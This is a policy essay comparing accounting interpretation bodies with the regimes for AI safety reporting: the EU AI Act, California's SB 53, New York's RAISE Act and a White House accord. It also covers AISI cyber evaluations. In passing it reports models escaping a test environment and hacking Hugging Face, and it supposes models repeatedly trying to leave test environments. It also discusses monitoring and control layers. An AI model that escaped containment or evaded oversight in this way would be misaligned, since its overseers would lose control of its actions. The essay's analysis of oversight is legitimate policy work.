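The latest American question concerns stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuers aim to hold at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Many issuers promise to redeem them, and ASU 2023-08 does not cover tokens that give the holder an enforceable claim on other assets. Companies want to know whether they can count stablecoins as cash equivalents, the safe, short-term holdings that appear with cash on the balance sheet. Counting $100 million in stablecoins this way would make a company look much better able to pay its bills. FASB has proposed guidance, and comments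 were due by 19 November 2026, according to WICPA's *FASB proposes targeted improvements to GAAP* (2026). The committee's 2019 decision covered only currencies that give the holder no contract, so it does not settle the question for tokens with a redemption right.

### Whether a poor answer is better than none

The committee issued IFRIC 3 in 2004, despite being troubled by its effects, because companies needed something to follow. IAS Plus' *EFRAG proposes not to endorse IFRIC 3* (2005) reports that EFRAG thought the disadvantages of an answer "constrained by the interplay" of existing standards were too great.

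Accounting practice after the withdrawal gives the committee's side some support. Haupt and Ismer found that most companies in the European scheme recorded free allowances at zero, but others used market value. CDSB, a body that promoted climate reporting, told EFRAG that practices differed enough to make companies' accounts hard to compare. Analysts can correct for a known distortion. To undo the power company's €500,000 loss, they need only the number of free allowances and the two market prices. When companies use different methods and some report nothing, analysts may not know what to correct. The same reasoning makes the bitcoin decision acceptable, as long as companies disclose how much they hold.

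But neither answer was as uniform as this argument assumes. Under both, a company could choose between cost and revaluation, so two companies with the same allowances or the same bitcoin could report different assets and, over time, different profits. Loan agreements and bonus plans often use unadjusted reported profit, so an analyst's correction does not help a company that has breached a loan condition because of an artificial loss.

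There is little sign in the IASB's record that a poor answer pushes the standard-setter to repair the standard, which might have been another reason to want one. The IASB withdrew its answer on emission rights and kept its answer on cryptocurrencies, and both subjects are now on the same waiting list of four.

The IASB tried another approach in May 2026, when it held back the answer on non-income taxes. Its staff said the board was concerned about the outcome in particular situations and chose to explore amending IFRS 18 before letting the answer take effect. This is close to what the committee had sought in 2003, when it wanted to fix IAS 38 as well as interpret it. That is easier for a question about where a charge appears in the income statement than for emission rights, where the board thought it had to reconsider two standards at once.

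## Reporting questions that arise when an AI model changes version

A developer may change an AI model several times in a year while selling it under the same name, whereas a bitcoin remains the same asset even if its price triples. The model's successor may also be able to do things that it could not. A safety report that was accurate on publication can therefore mislead readers a few months later.

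On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, but two later OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. The figures below are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

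| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said AISI had expected the test to last much longer. The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect public use. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start.

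How large the change looks depends on the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a second evaluator, Irregular, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on a different set of challenges. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any in the top category. Someone who saw only Irregular's figures would think the new model was about twice as good, while AISI's figures show the old model never succeeding and the new one always succeeding.

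OpenAI told the public that the risk had changed. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber capability and Astra "Critical", the top level in its safety framework. But most disputes concern changes that a developer did not think it had to report.

### When an update counts as a new model

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 but did not publish its model card until about three weeks later. Google said the March release was experimental. Both explanations depended on the meaning of a term, "frontier" for OpenAI and "release" for Google, rather than on what the model could do.

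A developer can also change a model without renaming it. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed an earlier, weakly defended simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the model. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, it completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and solved an industrial simulation that no earlier model had solved. Both checkpoints were called Claude Mythos Preview, so anyone who looked up the April result would have found half the newer checkpoint's success rate.

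Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better at the first simulation. If the two were equally capable and succeeded nine times between them, the newer one would get six or more of those successes by chance about 18% of the time. The industrial result makes a real improvement more likely. If a rule required a new report whenever a checkpoint was measurably more capable, a developer that ran fewer tests would be less likely to find a difference, and so less likely to have to report.

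Two versions of a model can also differ in important ways when their success rates are the same. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had perfect scores on Zero Energy, but the newer model's median cost was about 61% lower, which would matter to an attacker paying for many attempts. According to Constantin, AISI's mid-November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra used a version that OpenAI had not yet released. The report of even a good outside test therefore needs to state how the tested version differs from the one on sale.

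### What the frameworks treat as a trigger

Early versions of the three main safety frameworks used numerical thresholds for when to test a model again. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever "effective compute" more than doubled. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's 2024 policy set the threshold at a fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning.

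Later versions rely more on judgement or on the calendar.

| Developer | What triggers new testing or a new report |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025 framework) | A frontier model for outside release; an agent, even an internal one, that substantially extends the frontier; new conditions of use that make the old report inapplicable; an incremental update with an unexpectedly significant gain |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025 framework) | The first outside release of a new frontier model; a later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance |
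| Anthropic (2026 policy) | A risk report on all relevant models up to a set date, in addition to system cards for new models |

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind wording is partly circular, because a developer has to know that an update brought a significant gain before it knows that it must test for one. A compute trigger avoids this problem because the developer can measure the computing power it used without testing the model, but it misses improvements that need little extra computing power.

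Anthropic's dated reports also avoid the circularity, but they leave a gap between reports. Anthropic published the first in February 2026 and the second in August. Listed companies handle a similar gap by reporting every quarter and announcing major events in between.

### Models that only the developer uses

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident triggered no disclosure rule, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* explains. If developers have to report on a model only when they release it, they owe the public no report when the model causes harm before then.

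In August, OpenAI asked California to extend its AI safety law to models still in training, a year after lobbying against the law. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. That may be true, but the law's omission of models in training is still a gap.

Developers already report some information about unreleased models. While Astra was still upcoming, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for the model. It later confirmed the rating and, in a statement quoted by OODA Loop, said that a Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on unreleased models and discloses an internal model, "Model 2", that the company does not plan to sell.

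None of this defines when internal use begins. A model may spend weeks in training and testing, then go to a few researchers, and then to the whole staff. One possible date is the day a model becomes available to most employees, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, used when it studied Anthropic's research. That date would suit a rule about AI speeding up research, but it would be too late for the Hugging Face incident, which involved models that were still being tested.

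### When an old report needs correcting

METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about the danger of AI automating AI research. It objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it fully. Anthropic planned changes in response, so on 8 May METR published two reviews, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that took the expected changes into account.

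While Anthropic was revising its argument, the report no longer covered the company's strongest known model. METR noted that Anthropic's claims applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. They therefore didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, which outsiders were worrying about and whose result on the AISI simulation was already public.

The August report contained a different kind of correction. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and, once it disclosed it, retroactively raised its rating of one category of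 chemical and biological risk, though to no higher than "low".

Accountants distinguish errors from changes in estimate, and the distinction fits these two cases. If a company discovers that its published accounts were wrong on facts it could have known at the time, it has made an error and must correct the old figures. If it learns that a machine will last six years instead of eight, it has changed an estimate and adjusts only current and future figures. The missing filters resemble an error because they were already missing when Anthropic published its February report. A stronger successor model is more like a change in estimate because it does not make the old report wrong about the old model.

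Changes in results that come from better testing methods are harder to classify. According to AISI's summary, one of its 2026 posts reports that evaluators measure higher capability when they let a model use more computing power during a test. If a developer repeats a test in June with a larger computing budget and gets a worse result for a model it sold in January, the model has not changed, but its users have been exposed to the greater capability since January.

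### Thresholds that allow two readings

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a launch as High in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then complained that OpenAI had broken California's law, which prohibits misleading statements about compliance with a developer's own framework. When cyber risk was high, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

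According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the model's safety report, OpenAI had tried to clarify the wording by saying that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods.

OpenAI's staff may well have always intended this reading, but OpenAI published it in the same document that relied on it. If a company wrote its own accounting standard and then explained in its annual report that an unclear sentence in the standard did not apply to that year's largest contract, investors would discount the explanation even if it were correct.

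A dispute over Anthropic's August report concerned how the company described AI's effect on the speed of its research. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

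METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the METR team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

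Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with much of what METR had found. McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic already appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers both expected and observed speed-ups, and Anthropic said it based its statement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

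OpenAI and Anthropic applied different burdens of proof. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having crossed its threshold without definitive evidence, while Anthropic reported in August that it was below a factor of two, though it privately thought a higher figure plausible. The companies may have had good reasons for this difference, since the thresholds concern different dangers. But readers comparing the two reports still need to know how sure each company had to be before it declared a threshold crossed. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its February report, so even its own two reports need to be compared carefully.

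### The arithmetic of delay

A model's "time horizon", as METR defines it, is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 3.2 in six months and 10 in twelve. If the best model has a time horizon of 10 hours today, the best model a year from now could have one of about 100 hours if the trend holds.

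The table applies this rate to the time some accounting answers took.

| Accounting answer | Time taken | Growth in task length over that time |
|---|---|---|
| Losses from the attacks of 2001 | 17 days | 1.1 times |
| Set-up costs of cloud software, tentative to final | About 4 months | 2.2 times |
| Battery contracts, tentative to final | 7 months | 3.8 times |
| Preferred-stock dividends, EITF vote to final rule | 13 months | 12 times |

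Outside review of safety reports has also been slow on this scale. Anthropic's August report covered the period to 15 July and came out on 14 August. METR's review followed on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage period ended, which was long enough for the length of tasks AI models can complete to double.

A fixed interval between tests also covers a different amount of progress when the rate of progress changes. In 2024 the time horizon doubled about every 185 days, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), so it would have roughly doubled between tests under Anthropic's six-month trigger of that year. At the current rate, it more than triples in six months.

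None of these factors measures hazard. METR's tasks are largely about software, and a model that can do ten times as much routine programming is not ten times as dangerous. Danger also depends on safeguards, who has access and how well potential victims protect themselves. The measure also covers some kinds of ability better than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at work requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

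AISI's cybersecurity measure is closer to a particular hazard. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Over a year's delay, that length would grow by a factor of about 5.9 at the newer rate and 2.8 at the older one. Later models exceeded the trend. Even with this measure, no one could have predicted that Zero Energy would go from unbeaten to beaten every time within one generation of models.

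### Questions of wording and questions of fact

An interpretation could settle part of each dispute without any new research.

| Dispute | What an interpretation could settle | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Whether an experimental release counts, and whether a report must identify the checkpoint tested | Whether the new checkpoint is more capable |
| Internal use | Whether reporting starts at testing, first use by staff or general access | What the model can do at that point |
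| Old reports | Which discoveries require a correction to the original text | How much the risk differed from the published rating |
| Thresholds | How sure a developer must be before it treats a threshold as crossed | Where the model stands |

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is almost entirely about wording. Someone has to decide whether High cyber capability alone requires the extra safeguards or whether the model must also be able to work independently for long periods. More testing would not answer that, but once the wording was clear, OpenAI would still have to show how independently the model could work.

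Whether acceleration has reached Anthropic's factor of two is mostly a question of fact. According to Brinsa, METR's main benchmark analysis gave an acceleration of about 1.9, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A ruling that "a factor of 2" includes 1.97 would not narrow that range. A ruling on the burden of proof would help more, because Anthropic could apply it while the range was still wide. If the framework required action once a factor of two was plausible, Anthropic's private estimate would have been enough to require it in August.

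The EITF's draft on the attacks of 2001 also failed because of measurement problems. Outsiders trying to check Anthropic's factor of two have the further problem that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

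## Who interprets AI reporting rules now

Whether OpenAI read its own framework correctly is a question of wording that someone with authority over the text could answer. In Europe, the European Commission supervises the largest AI models and publishes its interpretation of the rules. In the United States, California has a reporting law but no agency with general power to interpret it, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The federal government relies on a two-page voluntary accord.

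### The EU's Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act is the base standard in Europe. Since 2 August 2025, it has required any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market (the model's "provider") to document the model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

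A voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills in the details. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that opts out of a chapter cannot use the Code to show compliance with the duties in that chapter.

Before releasing a systemic-risk model, a signatory must send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If a planned change to the model undermines the developer's reasons for accepting the model's risks, the developer must finish an updated report before it releases the change. The developer still has to judge whether its reasons have been undermined. The full reports do not go to the public.

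Outside experts took about nine months to write the Code and finished more than two months after the Act's deadline. The Act tells the AI Office to encourage revisions "as appropriate" but sets no date for one. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

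### A compute test for modified models

In 2025 the Commission had to decide when a company that adapts somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one. It opened a consultation on 22 April, closed it a month later and published guidelines on 18 July, 87 days after opening the consultation and 15 days before the duties applied. Under the guidelines, a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model.

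Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ calculations. A software company that adapts the model using 1.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, or 30% of the original, does not become a provider. If it uses 2.4 × 10²⁵, or 40%, it becomes a provider with its own reporting duties.

The result is different if the original developer uses the same 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations to improve its own model. The guidelines treat everything a developer builds on one large training run as the same model at different stages, so whether the developer has to report on the improvement depends on the Code's test for updates.

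Like the 3% rule for special-purpose entities, the one-third test is easy to apply and easy to design around, because a company can stop at 33%. It also measures computing power rather than danger, and somebody can strip out a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first, so for now companies mainly learn from the test that they are not providers, which is useful for a small company to know. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation if it proves too high.

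Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so it could reject an interpretation in the guidelines. A provider could get a ruling by challenging a Commission decision, but that can take years. Until then, the guidelines matter because the Commission says in them how it will enforce the Act.

### European answers in 2026

The European Commission also publishes questions and answers on the Code and last updated them on 20 July 2026. Like the FASB staff's questions and answers, they need no comment period and have no formal authority.

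The Code's signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a session on 17 July 2026 about implementing specific measures. The taskforce resembles the Transition Resource Group for the revenue standard, but that group included investors, while the taskforce includes only the companies that write the reports and the AI Office, which receives them.

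The European Commission published a longer answer, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), on 28 October 2026. It covers how providers should interpret Commitment 8 of the Code and what they should do first. Under Commitment 8, a provider must decide who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk and assign four jobs: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

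The report starts with the ordinary meaning of the text, then considers the surrounding provisions and related law, and then the commitment's purpose. It also applies general principles of EU law, such as proportionality, and compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries. From this it derives priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for assigning the four jobs.

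This method keeps the answer close to the base standard, much as the IFRS Interpretations Committee tries to do. But the answer has less force than an agenda decision because it is research with recommendations. A provider that follows the checklist has good evidence of care but no guarantee that the AI Office will be satisfied. The report also came more than 15 months after the Code and almost three months after the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

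The AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests revealed what the office expects of providers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A company that receives such a request learns something about how the office interprets the company's duties, but its competitors may not learn this until a lawyer publishes an article about it. American companies were in a similar position until 1984, because audit firms negotiated hard cases privately with the SEC.

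Companies and civil society groups advise the Commission through the Act's Advisory Forum, which has no power to decide what the Act means. Uuk reports that the forum held its second meeting on 16 November, elected one co-chair for commercial interests and one for non-commercial interests, and adopted rules of procedure.

The Commission therefore writes the guidelines, chairs the taskforce and imposes the fines. Companies can be fairly sure that its enforcement will match its answers. But no separate body can reject a poor answer before it takes effect, whereas FASB can reject a recommendation from the EITF.

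### California's undefined word

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Any developer that releases a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, must publish a transparency report by the time of release. A system card can serve as the report.

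Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. All frontier developers have to report critical safety incidents to the office, generally within 15 days.

The law counts later training towards the 10²⁶ threshold, so it covers a model that starts at 9 × 10²⁵ calculations and receives another 2 × 10²⁵ in updates. But the law does not define "substantially modified" or give any agency the power to define it. The emergency office has a much narrower power to make rules on whether a federal reporting duty may replace the state's incident reports.

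A developer that is unsure whether a new checkpoint needs a report has to rely on its own lawyers. The state's attorney general, who alone can enforce these duties, may disagree and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A court would then decide. The attorney general issues formal legal opinions, but only public officials can ask for them.

Even a court case might not settle what the wording means. The ban on misleading statements about compliance with a framework does not cover statements that a large developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. If the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex reached a court, a judge could find OpenAI's reading reasonable without deciding whether it was correct. OpenAI would win, but other developers with similar clauses would learn little about how to interpret them.

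Because some of SB 53's terms may become outdated, the law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover "substantially modified". The legislature would have to pass any change, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. METR's estimate of the current trend implies that the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow about tenfold during 2027.

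### New York's new office

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less time than California allows.

The more important difference for interpretation is New York's new office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will be able to explain the law and make rules that add binding detail. New York normally allows the public 60 days to comment on a proposed rule.

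The department has given quicker answers on other subjects. In October 2024 it wrote to the companies it supervises to explain how its existing cybersecurity regulation applied to risks from AI. The letter stated that it imposed no new requirements, so in accounting terms it was an interpretation. If the new office wrote a similar letter about when an update needs a fresh report, developers would probably follow it for their California reports too, because the two laws are so alike. But the letter would have no authority in California, and the state's attorney general could take a different view.

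A federal law could remove both state regimes. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* summarises a proposal to override state AI laws without creating a new regulatory body. The proposal was not law when AGORA collected its copy in July 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress as still at an impasse at the end of September, despite earlier attempts to override state rules. If Congress adopted the proposal as summarised, developers could lose New York's office without gaining a federal one to consult.

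### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A developer monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements.

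The accord had no dates until a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX then agreed to do.

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
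| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before they need standards for the controls the auditors will check. A financial auditor knows the accounting rules before accepting a client, but an AI auditor hired in December may have to agree on the scope of the work before learning the standards. Or the auditor may have to help write them, which would make it harder to judge the standards independently. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

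The companies appear to be writing the standards themselves. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". The accord also commits the signatories to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The six could agree on a common minimum there, but the December commitment doesn't require one. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that communication with the government will now go through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. If so, the forum is the most likely place for the companies to work out shared wording, but it has no authority over anyone who disagrees.

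Within the government, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force is responsible for the accord. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence. He chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows firsthand how the SEC works with FASB. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. This group would be the obvious place to send questions, but the White House has not announced a procedure for doing so, and the task force's first meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

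The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days end on 12 February 2027. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk that will cover "model control and accountability" (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It will also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Any of these efforts could lead to clearer definitions, though probably not before the companies must have their standards in place.

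The December statement leaves much undefined. It calls for controls that monitor "critical areas" and ensure that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways". Suppose two developers each find that a model tried to leave its test environment 40 times last quarter and succeeded twice. One counts every attempt and reports 40 incidents to its board, while the other counts only successes and reports two. The second developer might even omit those two, arguing that the test was meant to provoke such behaviour, so it was not unexpected. Each developer's auditor could still confirm that the developer had followed its own standard.

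The word "independent" is just as open to interpretation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from strict entry requirements, but her description of the gap is accurate. She wants assessors to use defined criteria, disclose their commercial relationships and submit to independent quality review.

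The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence has some of the government's technical expertise and is formally independent, so it might be a natural source of answers. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Developers and the public would find it harder to trust the center's interpretation of a disputed term if they thought the White House had influenced it.

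### Proposals for new bodies and new guidance

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (Council on Foreign Relations), describes the plan. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one.

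The model for the new body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and the SEC oversees. Nguyen and colleagues think this could work but worry about who would pay. They compare developers funding their own evaluators to bond issuers paying credit-rating agencies, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let industry pay for shared testing tools but not fund whoever defines "safe" and "tested". Separate public-interest institutions would run the evaluations.

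They also argue that certifying a model at one moment fails when the model keeps changing. They would instead certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and require the new body to revise its measurement methods regularly. These revisions would keep the base standard up to date, but neither their article nor the plan as they describe it includes a way to get a quick answer about the current text.

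FINRA already has such a procedure, though, so a close copy could include it. Under US securities law, FINRA normally needs the SEC's approval to change a rule. But an interpretation of an existing rule can take effect as soon as FINRA files it, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend it. This immediate effect is similar to how the EITF worked in its early years. FINRA also answers written questions from brokers.

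Two other proposals would apply existing reporting rules to AI. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft the non-profit published in July, helps companies decide what to tell investors and others about AI under standards they already use, including the sustainability standards issued under the IFRS Foundation. The draft covers how a company governs AI, how AI affects its strategy, and how it manages the risks and measures its performance. It adds no new requirements and leaves the definition of "material" information to the existing standards.

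The draft is in effect a large interpretation written by a body with no authority over the base standards. It could spread quickly if companies and investors find it useful, and Partnership on AI plans to refine it with experience. But the Partnership has set no timetable for answering new questions, and a company that reads a standard differently can ignore the draft. The Partnership's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* distinguishes reporting to investors from system cards, which serve other readers. The draft therefore would not settle when a new checkpoint needs a new system card.

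The AI Disclosures Project, a research programme at the Social Science Research Council, would rely on the SEC. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) ask the SEC to publish guidance on which AI activities and risks companies must already disclose. They also want a permanent section on AI in annual reports and a new item for AI incidents on Form 8-K, which companies use to announce major events within four business days. Their model is the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents.

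They examined 7,856 AI-related filings on that form, from 1,741 companies, between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals and financial results. This is weak evidence that companies hid incidents, since the form had no item for them and some companies may have had none to report. But it suggests investors will not learn much about AI incidents from the form as it stands.

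This proposal comes closest of the four to providing for quick interpretation, because the SEC's staff can issue guidance without a comment period. Bulletin 121 on crypto-assets showed how fast the staff can act and how much resentment they can cause by not consulting first. The proposal does not include a standing group to take new questions.

Its main limit is the word "material", which here means important to a reasonable investor. If a model gave one user dangerous help with a pathogen, but nobody was hurt and the developer's revenue did not change, the event would matter greatly to public health officials. The company might still reasonably conclude that its share price would not be affected. Strauss and colleagues prefer this test to technical thresholds, which they consider arbitrary. The test suits their purpose, but disclosures based on it could not replace a safety report.

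### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who may explain the base standard | Speed and consultation | Authority of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, and finally the Court of Justice | 87 days for the 2025 guidelines, including a month of consultation | Guides the Commission's enforcement but does not bind the Court |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office, with discussion in the Signatory Taskforce | Questions and answers at any time; more than 15 months for the report on Commitment 8 | Informal |
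| California's SB 53 | No agency for most terms; the courts if the attorney general sues | No set time, and no public consultation in a lawsuit | A court's ruling binds the parties and may set a precedent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services, subject to the courts | Normally 60 days of comment for a rule; letters can be faster | Rules bind, letters do not |
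| White House accord | Nobody named; each company in practice | Company standards due by 31 January 2027, with no required consultation | None outside the company |

Suppose a developer in January 2027 improves a model without starting a new training run, keeps its name, and finds that it has become much better at breaking into computer networks. Under the EU's guidelines, it is still the same model. Under the Code, the developer must update its report to the AI Office before release if the improvement undermines its earlier assessment. In California and New York, the developer has to decide whether the change is large enough to require a new public report. New York's office could clarify that, but it will be in its first month and may not have issued any guidance yet. The accord doesn't require a public report.

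Several questions have no one with authority to answer them:

- **When is a model "substantially modified" in California?** No agency can make a rule on this, so a developer may find out only after a lawsuit.
- **What does an unclear sentence in a developer's own framework mean?** The AI Office can challenge a signatory's reading under the Code. In the United States, the developer is usually the only interpreter until a regulator sues, and under California's law a reasonable mistake may be excused.
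- **How sure must a developer be before it declares a threshold crossed?** OpenAI and Anthropic have used different burdens of proof, and no American body can make them use the same one.
- **What do "critical areas", "unexpected" and "independent" mean in the accord?** The signatories can each choose a definition, and the working group has no announced power to overrule them.
- **Does one report satisfy every regime?** The Commission can speak for Europe and New York's office for New York, but nobody can give an answer that covers both.

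## The case for and against an interpretive body for AI safety reports

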